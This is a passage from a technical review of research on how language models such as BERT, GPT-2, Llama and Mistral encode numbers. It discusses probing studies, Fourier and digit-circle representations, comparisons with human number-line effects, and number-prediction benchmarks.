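where the sum runs over all N numbers and ν takes the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. The exponential is a wave that completes one cycle every 1/ν numbers. If the embeddings contain a pattern with that period, the products add up, and if they don't, the products mostly cancel. The squared length of F(ν) is called the power, and a peak in the power at ν = 1/T is a Fourier spike at period T.

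Suppose a single feature is +1 for the even numbers from 0 to 9 and −1 for the odd ones. At ν = 1/2 the wave has the same values, so all ten products are +1. Their sum is 10, F is 10/√10, and the power is 10. At every other frequency the products sum to zero and the power is exactly zero, so the spectrum has a single spike, at period 2.

By contrast, a feature equal to n has its power concentrated at low frequencies, with no spike at period 2. Excluding ν = 0, which reflects only the average, its power falls smoothly from about 26 at ν = 1/10 to 2.5 at ν = 1/2 (period 2).

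GPT-2 has both kinds of structure. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version, and found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. All four periods can come from features that depend only on a number's last digit. Such features repeat every ten numbers, and the transform breaks them into waves of period 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on only addition problems, the embeddings had no such spikes, so the pattern in GPT-2 comes from its training on ordinary text.

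Waves and a rough number line can together give a number's exact value. Suppose one part of the vector places a number within 4 of 70, and another shows that it ends in 2. The only number that fits both is 72.

### Reading exact values from newer models

Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe around this structure. It assigns every integer from 0 to 999 a fixed code made of sines and cosines. Training fits two linear maps into a shared 100-dimensional space, one from the model's embeddings and one from the codes. To decode an embedding, the probe picks the integer whose code matches it best in that space. The code for 72 follows from a formula, so the probe can output 72 even if that numeral was not in its training set.

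They compared this probe with a linear probe, a linear probe for logarithms and a probe that used binary codes. They trained each probe on 95% of the numerals and tested whether it predicted the exact values of the rest, rotating the split until every numeral had been tested. The sine-and-cosine probe was the most accurate and was nearly perfect on most of the models. The probes scored zero on random vectors and on real embeddings with their numbers shuffled. The codes alone therefore can't produce the right answers, so the pattern must already be in the embeddings.

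Kadlčík and colleagues chose Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2, in sizes from one billion parameters up, because each has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, which BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 do not. Their result disproves the general claim that training on text can only produce imprecise number vectors, but it doesn't change the 52% figure for BERT. A similar correction is likely for GPT-2 because of the spikes. Fu and colleagues found that a linear probe can read the last digit in GPT-2 almost without error for numerals with their own token, which a spike alone does not guarantee. None of these newer studies probed BERT or RoBERTa.

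The exception was the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters. Its embeddings have little regular wave structure, and the probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any smaller OLMo 2 model, so it must represent numbers in a form that the probe was not built to find.

### Digits on circles

The waves suggest that models store numbers partly as digits. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) tested this in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It also did not test BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Levy and Geva had noticed that Llama 3 and Mistral make odd arithmetic mistakes. For a sum whose answer is 833, they expected a wrong answer like 823 or 633 to be more likely than 834. When Llama 3 added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100.

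Comparisons showed the same pattern. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 pairs of numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171, and asked which was larger. The model got 8% of pairs wrong when the hundreds digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 6% when the units digit differed. If it compared positions on a number line, it should have made the fewest errors on the hundreds, where the two numbers are furthest apart.

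Their probe maps a hidden state to a point in a plane and compares it with a circle on which the ten digits sit 36 degrees apart, so a 7 belongs at 252 degrees. They trained one probe per digit position on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested it on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time for Llama 3 and 92% for Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%. Base 5 did better, perhaps because 5 divides 10, but still far worse than base 10.

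Mistral receives each digit as a separate token, so it is not very surprising that it represents numbers by their digits. Llama 3 receives 375 as a single token and has to learn its digits from how people use the number, so its 91% is the more informative result. The probes had not been trained on number words, but at the best layer they still decoded 69% of the words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3. By contrast, the word vectors that Naik and colleagues had tested mostly did not link 3 with "three".

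A probe that put all 2,000 numbers on one circle was right less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva take this as evidence that the models represent digits rather than values. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so even a good representation of magnitude would fail the test if it were slightly noisy. The result rules out an exact number line but not an approximate one alongside the digits. Levy and Geva allow that the models may hold several representations at once.

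They also tried to change a number by editing its digits in its vector. They gave Llama 3 a prompt such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a straight number line worked less than 1% of the time. So the model uses the digit circles to some extent, but the low rate of exact success suggests it also gets the number from elsewhere.

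### Magnitude in running text

There is also good evidence for the approximate number line. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number from the hidden state at its last token. They used seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B, but not BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Their main data set consists of questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", with numbers of two to nine digits.

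For Mistral-7B, the probe at the best layer explained more than 99.8% of the variance in the numbers' logarithms (R² above 0.998). However, a probe that used only the digit count would already reach an R² of about 0.98, because the numbers span eight orders of magnitude. The digit count is also easy to obtain, since Mistral reads one digit per token. The typical error is better evidence, because half of the probe's estimates were within 2.3% of the true value, far closer than the digit count alone would allow.

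Even this precision depended on the uniform wording of the questions. A probe trained on ordinary decimals dropped to an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation dropped to 0.34 on decimals. A probe trained and tested on numbers in arXiv papers reached an R² of 0.51, with half of its estimates within 19% of the true value. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles and that the model may store them along different directions. If so, a single linear probe would miss some of them. BERT and GPT-2 also learned from text in which numerals have many uses, so a high score on bare numerals may overstate how well a probe could read a number's size in an ordinary sentence.

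The models often failed to give this information in their answers. Mistral-7B was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when asked which of two numbers was larger with one worked example in the prompt. It almost always named the second number. A linear probe on its hidden states identified the larger number 96% of the time. Qwen3-8B, the best of the seven models, answered 70% of the questions correctly, while its probe was right 99% of the time.

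The information may appear too late for the models to use, since the best probes for scientific notation read layers near the top, with few layers left after them. Across the seven models, those with better probes in the first three layers also tended to give more accurate answers, even though these early probes were poor. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the task, accuracy rose to 92% on average, and to 95% when they also rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the comparison. This suggests that better internal representations help the models answer correctly, although the training changed both the representations and the answers at once.

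### What a successful probe proves

The gap between Mistral's answers and its hidden states is the clearest case of a model not using information it contains. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap (2025)* describes a similar mismatch in text embeddings, which represent a whole passage by one vector. Numbers were easier to decode from the embeddings of encoder models, which include BERT, than from those of large language models, but the large language models were better at finding the passage with the right number in it. Ranking the models by probe score would therefore have put them in the wrong order for that search task.

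A flexible probe can also learn part of the task itself. In the study by Wallace and colleagues, a probe on vectors from an untrained character network beat a probe on BERT's vectors in every column of the table. When the task was to find the largest number in a list, with numbers up to 9,999, the probe on the untrained network scored 84% and the probe on BERT scored 52%.

An untrained network's vectors still preserve a numeral's characters, and the probe learns during its own training that a 4 in the thousands place counts for more than a 9 in the units place. A good score with such a probe therefore shows that the vectors identify the digits, but not that the model has computed the number's magnitude. A comparison with random vectors can't reveal this problem, because random vectors contain no information about the digits. A linear probe is less able to learn the conversion from digits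 to magnitude itself, and BERT does worse with one. In the range up to 999, its typical decoding error was 64 with a linear probe and 29 with a three-layer network.

A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because a vector can contain a number's value without the probe recovering it. Wallace and colleagues gave their probe only the logarithm of each number, which fully determines its value. For numbers up to 9,999, the probe still scored only 68% at finding the largest in a list, lower than with GloVe vectors. Similarly, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 adds almost perfectly, although the best available probe can't read the numbers' values from its embeddings.

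Frequency remains a possible shortcut for estimating rough magnitude. In the web counts by Dorogovtsev and colleagues, the frequency of non-round numbers fell with an exponent of 1.3, and the frequencies of numbers of similar size differed by about 10%. Someone who knew only how often such a number occurs could therefore estimate its size to within about 8%, or 400 for a number around 5,000. BERT's typical decoding error in the range up to 9,999 was 432. The similarity may be a coincidence, and BERT splits most four-digit numerals into pieces, so it has no direct record of how common each of those numerals is. But Wallace and colleagues did not test a probe given only frequencies, so their scores can't show how much of BERT's information about magnitude goes beyond frequency.

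## Similarity studies: do the vectors form a human-like number line

A probe's score can partly reflect the probe's own training. Some researchers instead compare the vectors with each other to see whether numbers of similar size have similar vectors. They borrowed their tests from psychologists, who have spent half a century measuring how quickly people compare numbers.

### How people compare numbers

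As Cacioli recounts, Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer showed in 1967 that people judge which of two digits is larger more quickly when the digits are further apart. This is called the distance effect, and an example is that people compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2. The size effect means that people compare small numbers faster than large ones the same distance apart, so 1 and 2 take less time than 8 and 9. The ratio effect combines the two, with comparison time falling as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one grows, steeply at first and then more gently. The ratio is 2 for 1 and 2, and 1.125 for 8 and 9.

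The usual explanation is a mental number line. People place both numbers on it and judge which lies further to the right, which is harder when the two points are close together. To produce the size effect as well, the line has to be log-compressed, with the number N at position ln N. The gap between x and a larger number y is then

ln y − ln x = ln(y/x),

which depends only on their ratio. It is 0.69 for 1 and 2, 0.12 for 8 and 9, and 2.20 for 1 and 9. An evenly spaced line would explain the same reaction times if people's sense of a number became blurrier as the number grew, so the effects don't prove that the line is literally logarithmic.

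Most of these experiments used the numbers 1 to 9, because longer numerals also require people to read place value. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reviews experiments with two-digit numbers, in which reaction times jumped at decade boundaries and people processed tens and units separately. A smooth number line therefore does not fully describe even how people represent numbers above 9.

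### Cosines in place of reaction times

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (*Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, 2023) looked for the three effects in the small versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and in T5, BART and XLNet models of similar size. Their inputs were the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits, as lower-case words and as capitalised words. They used the version of BERT that ignores capitals, so the two word formats are the same for BERT. For every layer and format, they computed the cosine similarity of all 36 pairs of the nine hidden states.

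A language model has no reaction time to measure, so Shah and colleagues assumed that the more similar two numbers' vectors are, the longer it takes to tell the numbers apart. This let them turn each human effect into a prediction about cosine similarity, which they tested as follows.

- For the distance effect, they averaged the cosines of all pairs at each distance, from eight pairs at distance 1 to a single pair at distance 8. They rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line to the eight points.
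- For the size effect, they averaged the cosines of all pairs with the same smaller number and again fitted a straight line to eight points.
- For the ratio effect, they fitted the curve a·e^(−bx) + c, where x is the ratio of the larger number to the smaller, without averaging in this way first.

The score in each case is R², the share of the variation that the fitted line or curve explains.

They also tried to recover the number line itself with multidimensional scaling. This method places the nine numbers along a line so that the distances between them match the differences between their vectors as closely as possible. It receives no information about the numbers' values. Shah and colleagues put 1 on the left and correlated the nine positions with ln 1 to ln 9. These are the averages across layers and formats:

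| | Distance effect (R²) | Size effect (R²) | Ratio effect (R²) | Recovered line (correlation with log magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.960 | 0.827 | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| RoBERTa | 0.951 | 0.590 | 0.736 | 0.568 |
| GPT-2 | 0.932 | 0.540 | 0.709 | 0.636 |

All three models show a strong distance effect. BERT scores clearly highest on the size effect but lowest on the recovered number line, which is odd if both tests measure the same log-compressed line.

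This is partly because these averages mix numerals with number words. The next table separates the numerals and adds the next larger version of each model, each with about 350 million parameters.

| | Distance | Size | Ratio | Recovered line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, small, numerals only | 0.944 | 0.851 | 0.757 | 0.423 |
| RoBERTa, small, numerals only | 0.964 | 0.783 | 0.746 | 0.587 |
| GPT-2, small, numerals only | 0.986 | 0.853 | 0.681 | 0.828 |
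| BERT, larger, all formats | 0.903 | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.530 |
| RoBERTa, larger, all formats | 0.933 | 0.471 | 0.694 | 0.572 |
| GPT-2, larger, all formats | 0.956 | 0.592 | 0.718 | 0.711 |

GPT-2 matches BERT on the size effect when only numerals are tested. BERT's lead in the first table comes from number words, on which BERT scored 0.803, while GPT-2 scored 0.434 when the words were lowercase and 0.332 when they were capitalized.

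The ranking on the distance effect is also unstable, with BERT first among the small models and last among the larger ones. In larger BERT, the distance R² falls from 0.978 in the first layer to 0.502 in the last, while in larger GPT-2 it stays at about 0.95. The version of BERT that keeps capitals has a recovered-line score of 0.554, almost the same as RoBERTa's. Switching to this version of BERT therefore changes the score nearly as much as switching from BERT to RoBERTa.

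GPT-2's lead on the recovered number line is the most consistent difference between the three models. It appears in both sizes and is largest for numerals. But the models also differ in their training text, so their design may not explain the lead.

### What a perfect number line would score

The scores are easier to judge next to those of an ideal line. Suppose the nine numbers lie exactly on a line and the cosine between two of them falls in proportion to the gap. The tests would then give these results:

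| | Distance | Size | Ratio | Correlation with log magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Log-compressed line | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An evenly spaced number line has no size effect, since 1 and 2 are as far apart as 8 and 9. It still gets a perfect score on the size test because the test averages over all pairs with the same smaller number. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 are 4.5 apart on average, while the only pair whose smaller number is 8 is 1 apart. The test therefore measures the distance effect again, so BERT's score of 0.827 is not evidence that its number line is compressed.

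Of the four tests, only the ratio fit clearly separates an evenly spaced number line from a log-compressed one. RoBERTa's 0.736 and GPT-2's 0.709 are close to the score of an evenly spaced line, and BERT's 0.831 falls between the scores of the two lines. Noise also lowers scores, so a log-compressed line with some numbers out of place could score 0.72. The nine numbers are not enough to tell whether the lines in these three models are compressed.

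The distance test is also easy to pass. If the vectors had no order, but those for 1 and 9 were unlike the others and each other, the average cosine would still fall with distance, because pairs that are far apart include 1 or 9 more often. R² would then be about 0.71. The three models score well above that, so their vectors probably do have some order.

Both ideal lines correlate with log magnitude at 0.95 or more, so the lower scores for the recovered lines mean that some numbers are in the wrong place, not that the lines are compressed too much or too little.

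A wider range of numbers makes compression easier to detect. Cacioli used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Llama's best layers, differences in log magnitude explained 83% to 88% of the variation in the distances between vectors, while plain differences explained 14% to 32%. Log differences fitted better in all 16 upper layers of both models.

In every study of this kind, the cosines are not independent. Nine vectors give 36 cosines, and one unusual vector changes eight of them. To account for this, Cacioli shuffled the number labels 10,000 times. The shuffled labels fitted as well as the real ones less than once in a thousand shuffles. Shah and colleagues reported R² values for the three effects without such a test, so the good evidence for compression, as opposed to rough order, comes from newer models than BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

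### Changes between layers, and numbers out of place

The recovered line deteriorates in the upper layers of the two masked models. Its correlation with log magnitude falls from 0.739 in the first layer to −0.239 in the last in BERT, and from 0.602 to 0.186 in RoBERTa. In GPT-2 it starts at 0.526 and ends at 0.615. The distance effect also drops in the masked models, but less, from 0.979 to 0.890 in BERT and from 0.954 to 0.854 in RoBERTa, while in GPT-2 it stays near 0.93.

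In BERT, by contrast, the size effect rises from 0.617 in the first layer to 0.889 in the last, where the recovered line no longer resembles a number line. This further suggests that the size test does not measure a log-compressed line.

Shah and colleagues also checked which numerals were out of place, by comparing each one's recovered position with its expected position on a line from 0 to 1. Averaged over the six models, the error was 0.24 for 9, 0.13 for 2 and 0.11 for 5. The averages hide large differences between models:

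| | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The problem with 5 therefore occurs mostly in BERT. In GPT-2's number line, 9 is very far from 8, and 2 is too far to the right.

Shah and colleagues explain these errors by noting that many cultures use 9 in bargain prices, and that 2 has a special status even in languages with very few number words, such as Pirahã. The first idea is plausible, since 9 would appear in price contexts where 8 does not. The second is harder to connect to models that learned from English text. Neither has been tested, though a test could be as simple as retraining a model on text without prices.

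### Number lines in ALBERT's input embeddings

Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, found a similar order with a different method. They studied ALBERT, a lighter relative of BERT, in four sizes with two versions of each. They applied principal component analysis to the input embeddings, which context has not yet affected. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Like multidimensional scaling, it receives no number values, so it can't learn to put the numbers in order.

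Along the two main directions, the numbers from zero to twenty formed two long, separate clusters, one of numerals and one of number words. Values increased in the same direction in both, although zero and twenty were out of place and the numerals above ten crowded together. ALBERT therefore stores 7 and "seven" in different places but orders numerals and words similarly. Naik and colleagues had found little such correspondence in older word vectors.

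The numerals from 1 to 100 formed a horseshoe, with larger numbers closer together. Principal component analysis often produces this shape when items lie along a single scale and each resembles only its near neighbours, so the horseshoe is compatible with one underlying line. Some numerals evidently share something besides their size. Those ending in 0 lay nearer the middle of the horseshoe, as did 25, 75 and numbers divisible by a high power of two, and 100 stood out most.

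The words "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" were in the correct order in all eight models. The gap between "hundred" and "thousand" was the smallest, as on a logarithmic scale, where a thousand is one power of ten above a hundred and each later word is three powers above the one before. The ordinals from "first" to "seventh" were also in order, but "eighth", "ninth" and "tenth" lay close together and were often swapped.

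Wennberg and Henter judged all this from plots and did not fit a curve, so their results show order and crowding but not the degree of compression. They suggest that how often numbers appear in text may explain the crowding and the odd position of round numbers, but they leave this for future work.

### The same numbers in different sentences

The studies by Shah and colleagues and by Wennberg and Henter used numbers without a sentence around them. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences written for different tasks, with five sentences per task. Some sentences gave a quantity, such as "I have a total of 3 apples." Others compared two numbers, gave the result of a sum, named the next number in the sequence, or said a number was odd or prime. Hu and colleagues took the hidden states from three quarters of the way up BERT, GPT-2,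 Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics.

They then asked whether the nine numbers keep the same arrangement from task to task. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and uniformly rescales one set of points to bring it as close as possible to another. The remaining mismatch, called the disparity, is

M² = min ‖sXR + 1tᵀ − Y‖²,

where X and Y hold the number vectors from two tasks, s is the change of scale, R the rotation and t the shift. The average disparity was about 0.010. When Hu and colleagues shuffled which number was which, it rose to between 0.077 and 0.273. They left out the tasks about odd and prime numbers, whose arrangement was different.

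The arrangement therefore remains stable across large changes of context, which the earlier studies could not establish. But this does not show that it is a number line. Every task uses the same nine tokens with the same input embeddings, so any nine words with stable mutual similarities would also have a low disparity.

The evidence for a number line comes from the distance, size and ratio effects, which Hu and colleagues also measured. In BERT, all three effects appeared across the tasks they plotted. In the mathematical Qwen model, the distance and ratio effects were close to perfect, but the size effect appeared only when the sentence called for a larger number or the next one, not a smaller number or the previous one. Hu and colleagues published detailed plots only for these two models, which they describe as representative of the trends in all four, so there is less evidence for GPT-2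 than for BERT.

Some of the sentences may also have helped create the effects. In "A number bigger than two is three", the vector for "three" draws on the nearby "two". If the vectors for "two" and "three" are already similar, sentences of this form could make the vectors for successive numbers even more similar. The sentences about apples and other quantities don't have this problem.

These vectors also encoded whether a number was odd or even and whether it was prime. In the mathematical Qwen model, the direction that separates odd from even numbers was at 88.8 degrees to the direction of magnitude, almost a right angle, so the model can represent one without affecting the other. The direction for prime numbers was at 68.8 degrees to magnitude, perhaps because primes become rarer as numbers grow.

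### Numbers that share digits

A test on the numbers 1 to 9 can't show whether a model treats numerals as similar because they are written alike, since any two of these numerals differ by exactly one character. With longer numerals, similarity in value and similarity in written form can conflict. For example, 785 is closer in value to 791 than to 685, but it shares more digits with 685.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, measured both. They asked six newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not test BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. The numerical distance between x and y was

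d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|),

which for positive numbers equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger (a tiny constant handles zero). The spelling distance was the number of single-character changes that turn one numeral into the other.

Together, the two distances explained an average of 72.6% of the variation in the ratings. Numerical distance alone explained 61% and spelling alone 21%. These add up to more than the joint figure because numbers of similar size often share digits. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference lowered the joint figure to 57%. The ratings therefore follow a compressed scale but also depend on spelling.

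The mixture of numerical and spelling similarity shifted with context but did not disappear. Spelling alone explained 16% when Marjieh and colleagues wrote numbers in the form int(785), which marks a number in programming code, and 31% when they used str(785), which marks a string of characters. Inside Llama 3.1 8B, the output of a linear probe trained to predict numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with spelling distance.

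The confusion also affected decisions. Marjieh and colleagues asked the models to choose between two test tubes to get a compound at, for example, 785 parts per million, when the tubes were at 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the more similar digits (here 685) over the numerically closer one in 37% of cases with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. For GPT-4o the rates were 0.02% and 0.41%.

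BERT and GPT-2 don't receive the individual characters of a single-token numeral such as 72. Still, Zhou and colleagues found waves in GPT-2's embeddings that repeat every ten numbers, which would make 72 and 82 more alike than they would be on a smooth number line. A good fit for 1 to 9 is weak evidence of how these models arrange two-digit and three-digit numerals.

### How the effects develop during training

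If the effects come from text, they should be weak before training and grow during it. Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested this on Pythia, a family of eight autoregressive models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Unlike most released models, each Pythia model has 154 snapshots saved during training.

The number effects and the three other abilities tested developed mostly between 100 million and 20 billion tokens of training, within about the first 7% of the full 286 billion. After that, the number scores became unstable and did not improve further. Although the tests are lenient, this early growth shows that models do worse on them before learning from text.

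Larger models did no better. At the end of training, the distance R² was 0.947 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.846 for the 12-billion-parameter one. All eight models read the same text in the same order, so the exact timing may depend on that order.

The 2024 study also published the raw cosines for Pythia and several other model families. In Mistral 7B, the cosines between different numbers spanned only about 0.001, just below 1. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 magnifies these differences, so Mistral's distance R² of 0.641 describes a pattern in the third decimal place. The range was 0.042 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia and 0.286 in Falcon 7B. The 2023 study rescaled the cosines for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 in the same way. A high R² therefore indicates the shape of the pattern but not how much of the vectors it makes up.

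### Similar vectors and difficult comparisons

The link between cosines and reaction times is still an assumption. Shah and Varma (2025), who both worked on the original study, later warned in *The potential – and the pitfalls* that such links are often "quite distal", meaning that the model measure is far removed from the human one. They also noted that Pythia splits "Nine" into two tokens, so even the number words from one to nine are not always comparable.

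Cacioli tested the link more directly by asking models to compare quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama 3 8B behaved somewhat like people. Its accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Cacioli estimated that Llama needed a difference of about 20% to compare two quantities reliably. The usual figure for people is 10% to 25%, but the estimate for Llama is uncertain, with a range of 4% to 36%.

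Mistral 7B also has a log-compressed arrangement, but its accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio. When Cacioli asked it to compare two ordinary numerals, it was right only 50% of the time, consistent with the failure that Yuchi and colleagues found. A model with a human-like arrangement of vectors may therefore compare numbers as humans do, compare them differently, or fail to compare them correctly.

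Neighbouring numbers may also have similar vectors because they are about equally frequent. If counts follow a power law with exponent α, then ln count(N) = constant − α ln N. Vectors that encoded only the logarithm of frequency would therefore arrange the numbers along a log-compressed line and pass all the tests above without containing any information about quantity.

Cacioli checked this in Llama and Mistral with 26 nouns, matched to the 26 numbers by the probability the model assigned to each word. The distances between the nouns' vectors correlated at 0.41 to 0.66 with differences in meaning, but at only 0.04 to 0.17 with differences in frequency rank. Similar frequency alone evidently does not give two words similar vectors in these models. But the control is less decisive for numbers. Nouns differ so much in meaning that those differences could hide a small effect of frequency, whereas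 7 and 8 occur in nearly the same contexts, so frequency could account for more of the difference between their vectors.

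## Prediction tests: which numbers the models produce, and whether frequency drives them

A model's vectors can contain information about numbers that never affects its output, as Mistral's failed comparisons showed. In a prediction test, the researcher checks the output directly, by hiding a number in a sentence for the model to fill in or by asking for the result of a sum. Comparing the results with counts from the training text then shows whether the model does better on numbers that appear there more often.

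### Number words in everyday facts

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Birds have four legs?!*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on facts such as "A bird usually has two legs" and "A cube has six faces". Their dataset, NumerSense, comes from a collection of common-sense statements written by the public. They selected sentences containing "no" or a number word from "zero" to "ten", corrected them, and kept the 1,131 that every checker accepted. About a third concern everyday objects, and the rest cover biology, geometry, units and other topics.

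For BERT and RoBERTa, Lin and colleagues hid the number word and ranked the twelve candidates by probability. GPT-2 can't use the text after a gap, so they put each candidate into the sentence and ranked the completed sentences by GPT-2's probability for each. An answer was correct if the right word came first. Random guessing would score about 8%. Always choosing the most common answer would score higher, but they don't report that baseline.

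They also wrote 2,014 variants by adding an adjective that doesn't change the answer, such as "round" before "wheels". They published scores for the original sentences and for the full set of 3,145. The last column below is calculated from those two figures.

| | Original sentences | Full set | Variants alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.9% | 24.7% | 22% |
| BERT, small | 32.0% | 25.2% | 21% |
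| RoBERTa, small | 36.0% | 28.4% | 24% |
| BERT, larger | 37.6% | 27.2% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 45.9% | 35.7% | 30% |
| BERT, larger, fine-tuned | 50.0% | 43.6% | 40% |
| RoBERTa, larger, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 47.5% | 44% |
| People, from memory | 89.7% | 88.3% | – |
| People, with Wikipedia | 96.3% | 93.7% | – |

The fine-tuned models had extra training on 10,492 similar sentences. The figures for people come from 300 sampled sentences, using the majority answer from three people for each.

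The larger BERT beats the small one by almost six points on the original sentences, but this lead disappears on the variants, which suggests that much of it came from familiar phrases such as "four wheels". Some sentences may have more variants than others, though, so its disappearance could be partly due to a different mix of facts.

These 2020 results describe BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and are very little evidence of what language models can do now. The INK Lab at the University of Southern California, which maintains the NumerSense leaderboard, lists a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters in first place, though it still scores below people. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021) describes T5 without any fine-tuning as the best approach at that time. Scores for current models are hard to find, perhaps because the test answers are not public. The copy of the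 dataset on Hugging Face leaves them blank.

### Why birds get four legs

The larger BERT predicts that birds have four legs. To find out whether the word "bird" mattered, Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into the sentence "a … usually has … legs" and averaged the model's predictions for the number. The average probability was 39.3% for "four", 18.3% for "two" and 10.1% for "three". The larger RoBERTa produced the same order with lower probabilities of 20.8%, 9.0% and 8.1%. In both models, the most probable number was also "four" for "wheels", but "two" for "sides".

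The overall frequency of number words can't explain this, because one, two and three are each more common than four in the British National Corpus. The models seem to have learned which number usually comes before "legs". Four is a sensible guess for an unknown thing with legs, but the models adjust that guess too little when the sentence says "bird".

One likely reason is that writers seldom state what every reader knows. They rarely mention that a sparrow has two legs, but they might mention that a dog has three. Researchers call this reporting bias. If it applies here, BERT's training text contained few sentences that connect birds with two legs, and many about four-legged animals and furniture.

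Reporting bias could also explain the models' trouble with adjectives. Lin and colleagues chose many of the adjectives from a database of typical properties, and people rarely write that a car has four round wheels because wheels are always round. Fine-tuning on sentences that state such obvious facts raised the larger BERT's score by 12 points, which fits this account, although the extra training also taught the model what kind of answer to give. Lin and colleagues did not test the explanation, but a simple first test would be to count how often "two legs" and "four legs" appear near "bird" in Wikipedia.

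### Numerals in news and research papers

NumerSense covers only small number words with one correct answer. Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction*, used numbers up to 10¹⁶ from financial news and academic papers. They converted "five", "5" and "2 trillion" to plain values, hid one number per sentence, and trained several models to estimate it.

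The experiment used a considerably modified BERT. The best version first predicted the number's power of ten and then where the number fell between that power and the next, instead of choosing a token. For the other numbers in the sentence, new vectors representing their powers of ten replaced BERT's own numeral vectors. The experiment therefore tests how much the surrounding text reveals about a number's size.

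Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick used two measures. One is the share of predictions with the right power of ten. The other is the mean logarithmic error,

mean of |log₁₀ y − log₁₀ ŷ|,

where y is the true number and ŷ the prediction. An error of 0.5 means that the prediction is typically too high or too low by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. These are the results for financial news:

| | Right power of ten | Mean log error |
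|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the median training number | 5.5% | 1.88 |
| Pre-trained BERT | 74.6% | 0.50 |
| Pre-trained BERT, other numbers hidden | 66.5% | 0.66 |
| BERT's architecture, trained only on this task | 68.8% | 0.62 |
| Small recurrent network with BERT's word vectors | 71.5% | 0.58 |

Words alone were enough to predict a number's power of ten about two thirds of the time. Ordinary text evidently contains a lot of information about magnitude, which any model would need in order to learn magnitude by predicting words. A one-layer recurrent network came within about three points of BERT, so extracting this information doesn't take a large model. Pre-training improved BERT's score by about six points, but this could reflect better language processing in general.

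Some of the success comes from dates, which fall in a narrow range. When the hidden numbers were all dollar amounts, BERT predicted the power of ten correctly only 56.9% of the time, and the typical error rose to a factor of about 8. In academic papers it was right 81.0% of the time, but half the numbers in those papers are 9 or smaller, so always guessing a one-digit number would do fairly well.

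### Rewarding near misses

BERT's normal training gives no credit for a near miss. Sakamoto and Aizawa (2021), in *Predicting Numerals in Natural Language Text Using a Language Model*, tried a penalty that takes distance into account. For each hidden numeral, they multiplied the usual penalty by

(log y − log ŷ)²,

where ŷ is the model's first choice. A wrong answer close to the truth then costs little. They fine-tuned BERT with each penalty on four kinds of text, keeping every numeral whole instead of splitting it as BERT's tokenizer would.

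| | Exactly right, before fine-tuning | Exactly right, usual penalty | Exactly right, new penalty | Median error, usual penalty | Median error, new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 23.8% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Scientific papers | 40.1% | 45.5% | 48.4% | 33.3% | 25.5% |
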